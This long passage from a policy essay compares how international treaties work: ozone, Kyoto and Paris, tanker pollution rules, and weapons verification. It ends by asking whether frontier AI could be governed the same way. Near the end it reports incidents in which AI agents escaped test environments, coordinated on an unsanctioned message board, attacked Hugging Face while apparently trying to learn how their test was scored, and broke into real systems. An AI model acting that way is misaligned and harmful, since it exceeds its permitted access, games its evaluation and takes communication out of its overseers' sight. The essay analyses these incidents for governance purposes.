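On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if it had acted alone, but would have lost from Kyoto even if every other party had complied. In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's terms, it was a pusher on ozone and a dragger on climate. The EPA expected that uncontrolled CFCs would cause more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and that the Montreal Protocol would prevent most of them. Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to lower warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, because it left out developing countries and required only small cuts from the rest. They also expected moderate warming to do little damage to the American economy.

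American politics followed the same pattern under presidents of both parties. Ronald Reagan was not an environmentalist, but he signed the ozone treaty, and the Senate approved it unanimously. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries from new limits. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it.

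The estimates cannot have caused that vote, which took place before the Kyoto conference and about three years before the book appeared. Sunstein claims only that the senators had a rough sense of the costs and benefits. The two sets of figures are not fully comparable, because the EPA used a fairly low discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits. A lower rate would raise Kyoto's benefits too, but they would have to be 27 times larger to cover the costs. Even Nordhaus and Boyer's lowest cost estimate, $91 billion if every country could trade permits, is more than seven times the $12 billion in benefits. Two treaties are too few to prove a general rule, but the difference in expected costs and benefits is probably the best single explanation of American behaviour.

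Cost also helps explain why other countries accepted Kyoto. Russia's limit was its 1990 level of emissions, but its economy had shrunk so much that by 1997 it was emitting about 70 per cent of that. It could therefore comply without effort and sell its surplus permits.

Sunstein favoured a wider treaty that included developing countries and worldwide emissions trading. Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the US Congressional Budget Office, agreed that this would lower the total cost, but doubted it would much change which countries benefited. If they are right, a cheaper treaty could still leave the United States with little to gain.

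### What Kyoto changed

Kyoto far exceeded its own target, but much of the reduction in emissions came from the collapse of communist economies. The UN reported that 37 large polluters cut their emissions by 22 per cent, over four times the required average, according to *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026). Sunstein's figures show that by 2003 emissions were 58 per cent below the 1990 level in Latvia and 38 per cent below it in Russia, but 24 per cent above it in Canada and 42 per cent above it in Spain.

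Researchers who try to separate the treaty's effect from such changes mostly estimate that it cut emissions by between zero and 9 per cent. *The Kyoto protocol* (Maamoun, 2019) estimated that industrialised countries emitted about 7 per cent less than they would have without the treaty. *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail*, which matched similar countries with and without commitments, also found a reduction. But *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (Almer and Winkler) found very little evidence that binding targets had cut emissions in the largest countries that had them. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of comparison countries, since few countries without targets resemble Germany or Japan.

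Nguyen and colleagues found the largest effect, about 9 per cent, and no clear effect from the Doha Amendment. However, they counted every country that ratified Kyoto, including China, which had no limit to meet. Their estimate is therefore weak evidence of whether binding limits work.

Cutting emissions at home may also move pollution abroad. Suppose a country that emits 100 tonnes closes a steelworks that emitted seven, then imports the same steel from a country where making it also emits seven. Its own emissions fall to 93 tonnes, but its carbon footprint, which counts emissions from making its imports but not its exports, is still 100.

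Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, found almost exactly this pattern in 40 countries between 1995 and 2007. Kyoto commitments lowered a country's own emissions by about 7 per cent but left its carbon footprint unchanged. Net carbon imports rose by about 17 percentage points as a share of domestic emissions.

Aichele and Felbermayr also had to deal with selection bias. Members of the International Criminal Court were more likely to have Kyoto commitments, and joining a court for war crimes should not affect a country's emissions, so they used membership to isolate the part of Kyoto participation that had nothing to do with climate plans. The method fails if court members differed from other countries in other ways that affected emissions or trade. For example, most countries ratified Kyoto in 2002, just as China's exports began to surge after it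 joined the World Trade Organization, and court members may have bought more of those exports. The data end in 2007, a year before the limits applied, so they cover only what countries did in preparation.

Other estimates of leakage are lower. In a research summary on VoxEU, Aichele and Felbermayr put the extra carbon imports at about 40 per cent of the domestic savings, or 12 per cent if the savings were as large as they thought plausible. *The effects of the Kyoto Protocol on the carbon trade balance* uses a different measure and puts leakage at just over 4 per cent of traded emissions, but finds that results depend heavily on how researchers treat Eastern Europe. *The impact of climate legislation on trade-related carbon emissions 1996–2018* covers national climate laws in 111 countries and finds no significant leakage overall. Kyoto probably lowered its members' own emissions by a few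 per cent. Leakage cancelled some of that reduction, but complete cancellation looks like the extreme case.

### Emitters, industries and the price of leaving

Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone loss. The difference is smaller when measured by country. A few large economies made and used most of the ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, and the G20 countries, excluding the African Union, produce 77 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025). Within each country the problems differ more, because CFCs came from a few factories and went into a few kinds of product, while Americans burn fossil fuels, the source of about 98 per cent of their carbon dioxide emissions, in cars, boilers, factories and power stations.

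Replacing fossil fuels is much harder than counting these emissions, most of which officials can estimate from fuel sales. A refrigerator maker in 1987 had to change the refrigerant and some parts, whereas a country that wants to stop emitting carbon dioxide has to change most of its energy supply.

The companies and countries with the most to lose have also fought harder against climate treaties. The large CFC producers could hope to profit from substitutes, but American companies mostly opposed Kyoto. An industry-funded study predicted that it would eliminate 2.4 million jobs and cost each household $2,700 a year. An early government analysis had estimated that the average family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year. Sunstein considers the industry's figures wildly inflated, but they received a great deal of publicity. In Saudi Arabia and Russia, oil and gas revenues fund much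 of the state, so the governments share the industry's interests. DuPont's chemists and factories gave it a head start in making new refrigerants, but an oil exporter has no similar advantage in making solar panels.

Unlike the ozone treaty, neither Kyoto nor Paris restricts trade with non-members. Since January 2026 the European Union has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, as *Carbon tariffs, emissions leakage, and production relocation* notes. This may reduce leakage, but it gives no government a reason to join the Paris agreement or stay in it, because the charge depends on the goods and any carbon price already paid on them, not on whether the exporting country belongs to the agreement. The American government has instead threatened tariffs on countries that support a carbon tax on shipping, according to Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement*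 (2026).

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, one year after giving notice. It is the only country to have left twice. The treaty gave other members no way to punish it, but it also gained little by leaving, because it could have stayed and set itself a weaker target. By contrast, a country that left the ozone treaty in the 1990s would have lost trade in the controlled chemicals with nearly every major producer.

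Almost every country other than the United States has stayed in the Paris Agreement, including Argentina, whose president is politically close to Donald Trump, according to The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026). This shows that one large withdrawal need not lead many other countries to leave. It is weaker evidence of cooperation, since staying requires so little. The withdrawal may do more harm to verification. Newsmax reports that the EPA withheld American emissions data from the UN for the first time and is moving to end its programme for collecting greenhouse gas emissions reports.

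### Cheaper substitutes and harder talks

Solar power, wind power and batteries all cost far less now than when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol. If expensive substitutes were the main obstacle to a climate treaty, agreement should have become easier since then.

Policy caused some of this fall, but how much is hard to say. The estimate Barrett cites credits research with most of the fall for solar panels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of policy, because the research was both public and private, and factories grew partly because governments subsidised the buyers. There is some evidence that the treaties themselves helped. Tran (2020), in *International Environmental Agreement and Trade in Environmental Goods*, estimates that Kyoto raised members' exports of goods that prevent or reduce environmental damage by 31 to 32 per cent. That suggests companies responded to the commitments,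 as chemical companies did to the ozone treaty, but exports are an indirect measure of invention or cost. Governments might also have subsidised solar power without any treaty, to create jobs or import less fuel.

Support for clean technology may also avoid some of the leakage that taxes cause. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, a study of 49 countries from 2000 to 2020, finds that carbon taxes and trading schemes raise the emissions from producing a country's imports. Support for clean technology tends to lower the carbon intensity of those imports, possibly because foreign producers adopt the technology too.

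Cheaper technology has not made negotiations easier. In Dubai in 2023, governments agreed for the first time to move away from fossil fuels. At the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, more than 80 countries wanted to go further, but oil producers opposed them and the final text did not commit countries to a phase-out (Bardsley, *Final deal at Cop30 stops short of commitment to phase out fossil*, 2025).

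In November 2026 the conference in Antalya, Türkiye, ran two days late and ended without adopting its main political statement, the proposed Antalya Pact. More than 130 countries wanted the text to repeat the Dubai commitment, but Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted, according to Hindustan Times' *No deal*. The final draft did not mention fossil fuels, and the European Union, Britain, Panama and others rejected it, preferring no text to a weak one. Antalya was the first conference since Copenhagen in 2009 to fail to adopt its main decision.

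Countries also disagreed about money. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that in Belém they had promised to triple funding by 2035 to help poorer countries adapt to climate change, but in Antalya they could not agree on the amount to triple. The failure left the Paris Agreement in force and changed no country's target. Delegates adopted several narrower decisions but did not adopt one on cutting emissions. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to that decision too, according to an Indian research group cited in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

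Cheaper substitutes such as solar panels lower the cost of cutting emissions for fuel importers but threaten the income of fuel exporters, and a treaty that speeds up the switch makes the exporters' losses worse. The climate conferences decide by consensus, so a few exporters can block a text that most countries want. Members of the ozone treaty, by contrast, can tighten its limits by a two-thirds majority, and no government there depended on CFCs as some depend on oil. The talks in Antalya are therefore consistent with the claim that substitutes help, but they suggest that a substitute makes agreement easier only if the countries that lose from it can share in the gains, accept compensation or be outvoted.

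Countries can also switch without an agreement once a clean technology is cheap enough, and this seems to be happening for some uses. The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) attributes a recent fall in expected warming to the rapid spread of solar panels and electric cars in China and Europe. Emissions from fossil fuels still rose in 2025. The largest increase was in the United States, where demand for electricity grew and coal power rebounded, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. Solar panels can also replace coal in power stations much more easily than they can replace jet fuel or the coal in blast furnaces.

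### Whether Paris has lowered expected warming

The argument that Paris has worked depends on comparing events with earlier forecasts. Since 2015, renewable power capacity has grown three times faster than expected, according to *ONU* (2026), an account of the UN's latest *Emissions Gap Report* in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. dpa-AFX's *Global Warming Will Breach 1.5°C, Requiring Deep, Fast Cuts, UN Reports* (2026) adds that coal and oil supply has grown more slowly than projected. The UN report also draws on more than 220 policy analyses to argue that climate policies have significantly reduced emissions in many countries. Paris may have encouraged such policies by making governments publish targets regularly and giving companies reason to expect growing demand for clean technology.

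In 2024 the UN expected 3.1°C of warming by 2100 if countries kept their existing policies. A year later it expected 2.8°C, although 0.1°C of the improvement came from changes in method. The 2026 estimate is still 2.8°C. The UN now expects 2.6°C if countries also meet their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they meet their longer-term promises to reach net-zero emissions.

The estimate for pledges improved in 2025, to 2.3–2.5°C. The UN's revision of its figures for past emissions and the departure of the United States both affected the estimate. When the UN stopped counting the American pledge, the gap between what countries had promised and what their policies would achieve shrank. A treaty's record of compliance can improve when a country that was not going to comply leaves.

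None of these forecasts is an estimate of what would have happened without the Paris Agreement. Forecasters in 2015 may have underestimated solar power, and China had commercial reasons to build solar panels with or without Paris. Suppose the best joint policy would have limited warming to 1.8°C. If the world would have reached 3.3°C without Paris, then an outcome of 2.8°C gives the treaty an Oslo-Potsdam score of 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.33. If cheap solar power would have brought warming down to 2.9°C without the treaty, the score is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.09.

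The conference paper that found no detectable effect of joining the Paris Agreement is not conclusive either, because the few non-members could buy the same cheap solar panels as members. The agreement has probably lowered expected warming somewhat, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the ozone treaty reduced CFCs.

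## Ship oil and weapons treaties: what inspectors can see

A treaty that limits an activity needs a control point, meaning something to count or check, such as tonnes produced or equipment installed. Negotiators usually have some choice of control point. The ozone treaty, for example, limits production and consumption instead of emissions. For most treaties it is hard to tell how much the choice matters, because treaties with different control points usually address different problems. Oil pollution from tankers is an exception, because governments regulated the same ships using two different control points.

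### Two rules for the same tankers

After delivering its cargo, a tanker needs extra weight, called ballast, to keep it stable on the trip back. Until the 1950s, crews pumped seawater into some of the empty cargo tanks and washed out the rest. The oil left on the tank walls, about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, mixed with the water, and captains emptied the mixture into the sea before they reached port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the oil discharged at 400 tonnes on an average voyage and at least a million tonnes a year worldwide, twice as much as accidents released.

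MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, limits these discharges. Within 50 miles of a coast, a discharge must leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, a tanker may release up to 60 litres per mile and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over the whole voyage. A tanker that carries 100,000 tonnes could therefore discharge just under 7 tonnes instead of 400.

The same treaty requires large tankers to have separate ballast tanks, crude oil washing systems, or both. Separate ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing systems clean the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 must have one or the other, those built between 1980 and 1982 must have the separate tanks, and newer ones must have both.

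On cost alone, owners had reason to obey the discharge limits and evade the equipment rules. The separate tanks that the equipment rules required added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, and gave the owner no benefit. The discharge limits called for careful handling of the oil, which could save $17,000 a voyage. Oil companies had helped to propose the limits. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rules, and accepted them largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

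Downs and colleagues, citing Mitchell's research, report that discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit between 1954 and 1978, while compliance with the later rule on separate tanks was "almost perfect". The discharge figures predate the equipment rules, so the two are not fully comparable. But Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, also compared the same countries over the same period and found far higher compliance with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits. Mitchell recommends this kind of comparison between nearly identical problems.

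### Why owners fitted the tanks

To catch an illegal discharge, a patrol aircraft or ship has to find the oil and link it to a tanker. Outside the coastal zone, only the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, could prosecute a captain who exceeded the limit on oil discharged per mile. Owners can register their ships in a lenient country. Ships that fly the flag of a country other than their owner's make up 70 per cent of the merchant fleet's carrying capacity, according to Brookings' *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade*.

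Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could more easily check the limit on oil discharged over a whole voyage, since a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its oil. But the exporting countries presumably had little reason to look, because the oil mostly washed up elsewhere. Only 13 of the treaty's 57 parties reported any violations and penalties for 1989 (DiMento 2003, in *International Environmental Law*).

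Inspectors can see a missing ballast tank when the shipyard builds the tanker and in every port it enters afterwards. A port could refuse or detain a ship without the right certificate. One day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. An owner who saved $5 million by leaving out the tanks would lose that much in 250 days of detention, and would still have to fit them before the ship could sail.

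Private companies can also refuse to serve a ship. According to RUSI's *From Sanctions to the Scrapyard*, when governments sanction a tanker today, banks stop clearing its payments, insurers cancel its cover, and classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships, withdraw their approval.

Mitchell gives two further reasons. Governments could keep their costs down by adding the new checks to inspections they already carried out. The equipment also prevents most violations instead of only deterring them. With separate tanks, the captain no longer has oily ballast to dump, so compliance is mostly settled when the ship is built and doesn't depend on the captain's choice on each voyage.

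The equipment rules also made better use of differences between countries. Mitchell (1994) argues in a second article that success depended on these differences. A country that cared about its beaches could check the equipment on any tanker that entered its ports, whatever flag the ship flew. To enforce the discharge limits, it often had to rely on a flag state that did not share its concern.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of visibility, because the equipment rules made breaches easier to punish and less tempting as well as easy to see. Downs and colleagues reasonably emphasise the penalties, but detention would have been useless if port inspectors could not tell which ships to detain.

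High compliance with an equipment rule doesn't guarantee clean seas. In 2002 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cited a study estimating that ships illegally released more than eight times as much oil each year during routine operations as the Exxon Valdez spilled. That figure covers ships in general, so it does not show that the ballast tanks failed. A newer treaty, meant to stop ships from spreading invasive species in ballast water, has a similar weakness. It requires approved treatment systems but has no compulsory checks on what comes out of them, according to Riviera's *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges*.

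Ports and insurers also have power only over ships that need them. Joja (2026), in *How Iran, China, and Russia Use the Shadow Fleet*, estimates that oil under Western sanctions takes up 18 per cent of the world's tanker capacity, and some of the ships that carry it sail under false flags or none. Even these tankers probably have separate ballast tanks, because the tanks are part of the hull. A rule about how crews behave at sea would have stopped affecting these ships much sooner.

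### Chemical weapons: declarations, inspections and trade

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans developing, producing and using chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. It has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). The OPCW, which carries out the treaty, sends inspectors to watch the destruction.

Civilian industry is harder to deal with, because many of the chemicals have ordinary uses. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* points out that some solvents for ballpoint ink can also be used to make mustard gas. The treaty therefore lets companies keep using such chemicals but requires them to declare to their government what they do with the listed ones, and OPCW inspectors can visit to check. The inspectors can also investigate alleged violations, including through challenge inspections, which one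 member requests when it suspects another of a breach.

The burden on most companies was light. *Industry, business support CWC*, from the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, reported that the American government expected the treaty to cover fewer than 2,000 American firms. More than 90 per cent of them would do little more than fill in a two-page form each year, and about 140 would face routine inspections. The working group was campaigning for ratification, so it had reason to make the burden look small. Opponents replied that any inspection could expose trade secrets, and that small manufacturers would suffer most.

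The main American chemical associations supported the treaty anyway. They had helped negotiate the text and used that position to limit costs and protect company secrets, according to *Main Positions and Issues*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. They also had a strong commercial reason, because members must restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The largest association estimated that staying out would put $500–600 million a year of American trade at risk. Governments had designed these restrictions to pressure states that might be hiding weapons, but the restrictions also gave companies in law-abiding countries a reason to lobby for ratification.

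Critics suspected another motive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the industry hoped to sell more chemicals to countries such as Iran. Both explanations could be true, since both concern access to markets. Almost all of this evidence comes from the two sides of a lobbying campaign, so it shows what companies argued more reliably than how much each motive mattered.

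The treaty has been less able to control governments determined to cheat. After Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, the other members suspended some of its rights. They have restored these rights since the Assad government fell, and Syria destroyed 42 leftover munitions in August 2026, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. In the same statement, the UK accuses Russia of repeatedly using Novichok, a nerve agent, against individuals, and of using riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Declarations are better suited to tracking industrial quantities than the tiny amount of nerve agent needed to poison one person, which a government laboratory could make without involving the declared industry.

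### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons. It has 189 members but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Members can share information voluntarily and consult one another about suspicions.

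The Soviet Union helped create the treaty and then secretly broke it on a large scale. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect. The extent of the programme became clear only when scientists who had worked in it began to defect in 1989. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of weapons treaties and their lessons for AI, attributes the failure to the lack of verification and to excessive reliance on states' own reports.

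In the 1990s governments began negotiating a protocol to add verification. A joint paper by FAS and PhRMA, the American drug makers' association, describes the draft's three main elements. Countries would declare each year which of their facilities could serve both peaceful and military purposes. Members could demand an investigation of a suspected violation. Inspectors could also visit without any accusation, for instance to clarify a declaration.

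The drug companies accepted the declarations and the investigations of suspected violations, but opposed the visits, which they thought would expose confidential information for too little benefit. FAS thought the visits were essential. The journalist Lisa Seachrist reported that when American negotiators circulated a plan for "clarification visits" in the late 1990s, industry leaders protested in a letter to the president's national security adviser and other senior officials. A PhRMA official told Seachrist that a bad protocol would give a false sense of security and could damage a company's reputation by linking it to biological weapons. A badly handled visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994, which the State Department had coordinated, probably added to the industry's opposition.

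On 25 July 2001 the American government rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. The government said the protocol would "put national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Its chief negotiator, Mahley (2001), said it was working on other proposals and hoped to have them ready that November.

BioCentury's *Bush revisits biowarfare treaty* (2001) reported that the industry's fear of espionage had prompted the withdrawal. This probably overstates the companies' responsibility. They had objected to one element of the protocol, the visits, while the government rejected all of it and also cited national security. But the companies did weaken the case for the protocol, because without the visits inspectors would have had much less chance of checking a declaration.

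FAS's *Business backs the CWC* shows that PhRMA and the American biotechnology association both urged the Senate to ratify the chemical treaty, even though it allowed inspections. One plausible reason drug companies objected more to biological inspections is that their most valuable secrets, such as their strains of microbes and methods for growing them, are close to what a biological weapons inspector would want to see. Another is that American chemical companies stood to lose trade if their country stayed outside the chemical treaty.

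Some sceptics thought inspections could not work at all. The Cato Institute argued that only intent separates medical research from weapons research, and that a state with something to hide would declare the relevant rooms and documents confidential. Living organisms are also hard to inventory. An inspector can check whether ten tonnes of a chemical are still there, but a few grams of bacteria can quickly grow into a large stock, so the amount in the freezer is a poor guide to what a state could produce.

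Some industry experts were less pessimistic, concluding that monitoring need not expose trade or defence secrets. CSIS (2004), an American research centre, built on their work by planning trial inspections with senior industry scientists. Because this work produced plans and not trial results, it does not show that inspectors would catch a determined cheat.

Members returned to verification in 2022 by setting up a working group on strengthening the treaty. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report's text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The remaining disputes include whether any verification measures should be legally binding, which the United States has raised questions about. The group decides by consensus, and Russia and Iran have also objected to parts of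 the draft.

The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a conference of all members in 2027. Even if the session succeeds, inspections will not follow soon, because the draft would leave verification to a further working group. It would also create one body to review new science and another to promote cooperation. An Italian ambassador warned in August that the process could implode if the session fails.

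### Nuclear material: scarce and measurable

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, fissile materials whose atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Countries have to make plutonium in reactors and reprocessing plants, and highly enriched uranium in enrichment plants. These facilities are expensive and fairly rare. Both materials give off radiation, so inspectors can identify and measure them, which makes them a much better control point than a microbe. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount a country would need for a first bomb.

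At a declared plant, inspectors work much like auditors:

missing material = (opening stock + arrivals) − (departures + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30. It should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 82, the missing 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. This check is less reliable at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1 per cent measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras to see whether anyone has moved the material.

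Inspections in Iraq had a more serious weakness, which was that they covered only the nuclear material Iraq declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Through the 1980s inspectors found no sign that the declared material had been diverted. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site they had inspected regularly, in buildings they did not visit.

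The agency responded by looking for undeclared activity as well. In 1997 it approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment, and must let inspectors into more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and test the samples for traces of uranium or plutonium, which may reveal undeclared work. But the protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can refuse it.

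An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret programme in 2002, according to Wasil and colleagues, and the agency's inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Defectors likewise exposed the Soviet biological programme, and air samples revealed illegal CFC-11. Inspectors may therefore be more useful for checking a suspicion than for raising one. Checking is still valuable, because a rival government's accusation carries more weight after an independent body has confirmed it.

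Detection also has to lead to a response. The agency can't punish a breach, only report it to its members and the Security Council. The council imposed sanctions on Iran, and a 2015 deal eased them in return for limits on its nuclear program and close monitoring. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Inspectors reported that Iran was still complying at first, but Iran later reduced its compliance. Verification worked in this case, and the agreement weakened for other reasons. Downs and colleagues cite the strategist Fred Iklé's 1961 article *After Detection—What?* for the point that exposing a violation matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

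Inspectors also need governments to keep letting them in. Under START I, an agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors could stay permanently at certain sites in the other country and check every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic inspections instead. Russia stopped these in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads and missiles, but without inspections neither could easily confirm that the other did.

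### Choosing what to count

Only the tanker rules come close to isolating the effect of visibility. The weapons treaties differ in several other ways that could explain their records:

| Control point | Can inspectors see a breach? | Where they must look | Military gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil discharged at sea | Rarely | The open ocean | None |
| Separate ballast tanks | Easily | Shipyards and ports | None |
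| Listed chemicals | Often, in industrial quantities | Chemical plants | Limited for most states |
| Microbes and toxins | With difficulty | Almost any biological laboratory | Uncertain |
| Fissile material | Usually, if it is declared | A fairly small number of plants | Very high |

Military value is probably the most important of these differences. The American government had decided to destroy its chemical weapons before the Senate voted on the treaty, according to material published by FAS, so it gave up little by accepting inspections. Nuclear weapons are worth far more to a government that feels threatened, and Iraq and Iran took large risks to pursue them while subject to inspections. If the biological treaty had allowed inspections from the start, the Soviet government might have refused to join, or found other places to hide its weapons work.

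A treaty without inspections can also do some good. CBW Events observes that biological weapons have not spread in the way many people feared, and gives the treaty banning them much of the credit. The treaty deserves less credit if armies also found the weapons too unpredictable to be worth the trouble, which they may have.

Inspection also depends on how many sites there are to check and how widely civilians use the technology, and a treaty's designers have little control over either. Enriching uranium takes a specialised plant, whereas hospitals, universities and vaccine makers all have good reasons to grow dangerous microbes. Biological inspections are therefore harder to carry out, and more organisations have a reason to oppose them.

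Some scholars of international relations believe that rules and results both reflect what powerful states wanted anyway. Bernauer describes this view in *The effect of international environmental institutions* without endorsing it. The tanker case is good evidence against a strong version of it, since the two kinds of rule applied to the same states and had very different results. But the United States pressed much harder for equipment rules than most shipping states did, so the comparison does not fully rule out differences in power as an explanation.

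With these cautions, the cases favour a control point that cheaters cannot do without and that stays visible for a long time in a few places. Such a point often comes well before the harm occurs. Oil does its damage in the sea, but inspectors could check the ship more easily, and fissile material is easier to track than a finished bomb in a bunker.

Moving the check further back loosens its link to the harm. A tanker with the right tanks may still discharge oil when its crew washes out the cargo tanks, and a country whose nuclear accounts balance may have a secret supply. Negotiators therefore need some way to look for routes around the control point, as the atomic agency learned in Iraq. They also do better if whoever makes the check can withhold something the cheater needs. A port inspector who found no ballast tanks could hold the ship that day, while an atomic inspector who finds a breach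 has to wait for governments to agree on a response.

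## Whether AI risk meets the same conditions

Frontier AI in late 2026 meets some of the conditions that helped the ozone treaty succeed. Inspectors could count the chips that train the largest models, and several companies that build those models have asked for limits. But experts disagree about how large the risk is, no safer product can do everything these models do, and the United States and China are competing to lead in AI.

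*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan 2025), a preliminary working paper, gives the most pessimistic assessment. It argues that AI meets every condition that made arms control possible less well than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons do, including verification, substitutes and barriers to entry. The paper overstates the problems with verification and barriers to entry, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. It is more accurate about substitutes and military value.

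### A risk with no agreed size

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, found that experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control and nobody can regain it. Some thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but worth attention because the harm would be so great. About 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the report with the backing of 30 governments. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel to build a shared body of evidence. According to the newsletter Regroup Playbook, there is still fierce debate over whether, when and how AI will become catastrophically dangerous.

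Before 1987, scientists could use chlorine chemistry to estimate future ozone loss. Nobody has a comparable model for loss of control of AI, and experts disagree about whether careful engineering would be enough to prevent it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks very small. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

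Outsiders also have trouble getting evidence. A station on a remote coast can measure CFC-11 without a factory's permission, but people who study frontier AI depend mostly on what the companies show them. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data and staff. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic withheld much of the detail from the published version, partly because it might have shown others how to speed up, a risk that publishing ozone data did not carry. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the omissions make METR's work harder to check.

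The best new evidence in 2026 came from accidents. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

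These cases show that agents can escape a test environment and attack outsiders without being asked to, and that large numbers of them can do so together. They do not show that the models had lasting aims of their own, and they reveal little about the odds of a catastrophe. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's view that the Hugging Face incident did little tangible damage, but that more capable systems behaving the same way could do far more. Someone who expects AI systems to develop dangerous goals can read the incidents as early symptoms, while someone who trusts engineering can blame badly built test environments. The incidents may still make action feel more urgent, as the ozone hole did before scientists had explained it. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called the models'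 behaviour a "warning shot" and urged the companies to slow down together.

Nobody knows at what level of capability a catastrophe becomes possible, and groups in the threshold experiments mostly failed to cooperate under that kind of uncertainty. For the Montreal Protocol, the expected gradual harm was enough to justify the cuts. That argument is much weaker for AI, since the damage from incidents so far is small compared with what users gain. Repeating the 1987 calculation for AI would require guessing the most important number, the probability of a catastrophe.

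### What counting chips would catch

Developers train a model by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The total is

operations = chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 25,000 chips together perform 10¹⁹ a second. They would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California's AI safety law uses to define a frontier model.

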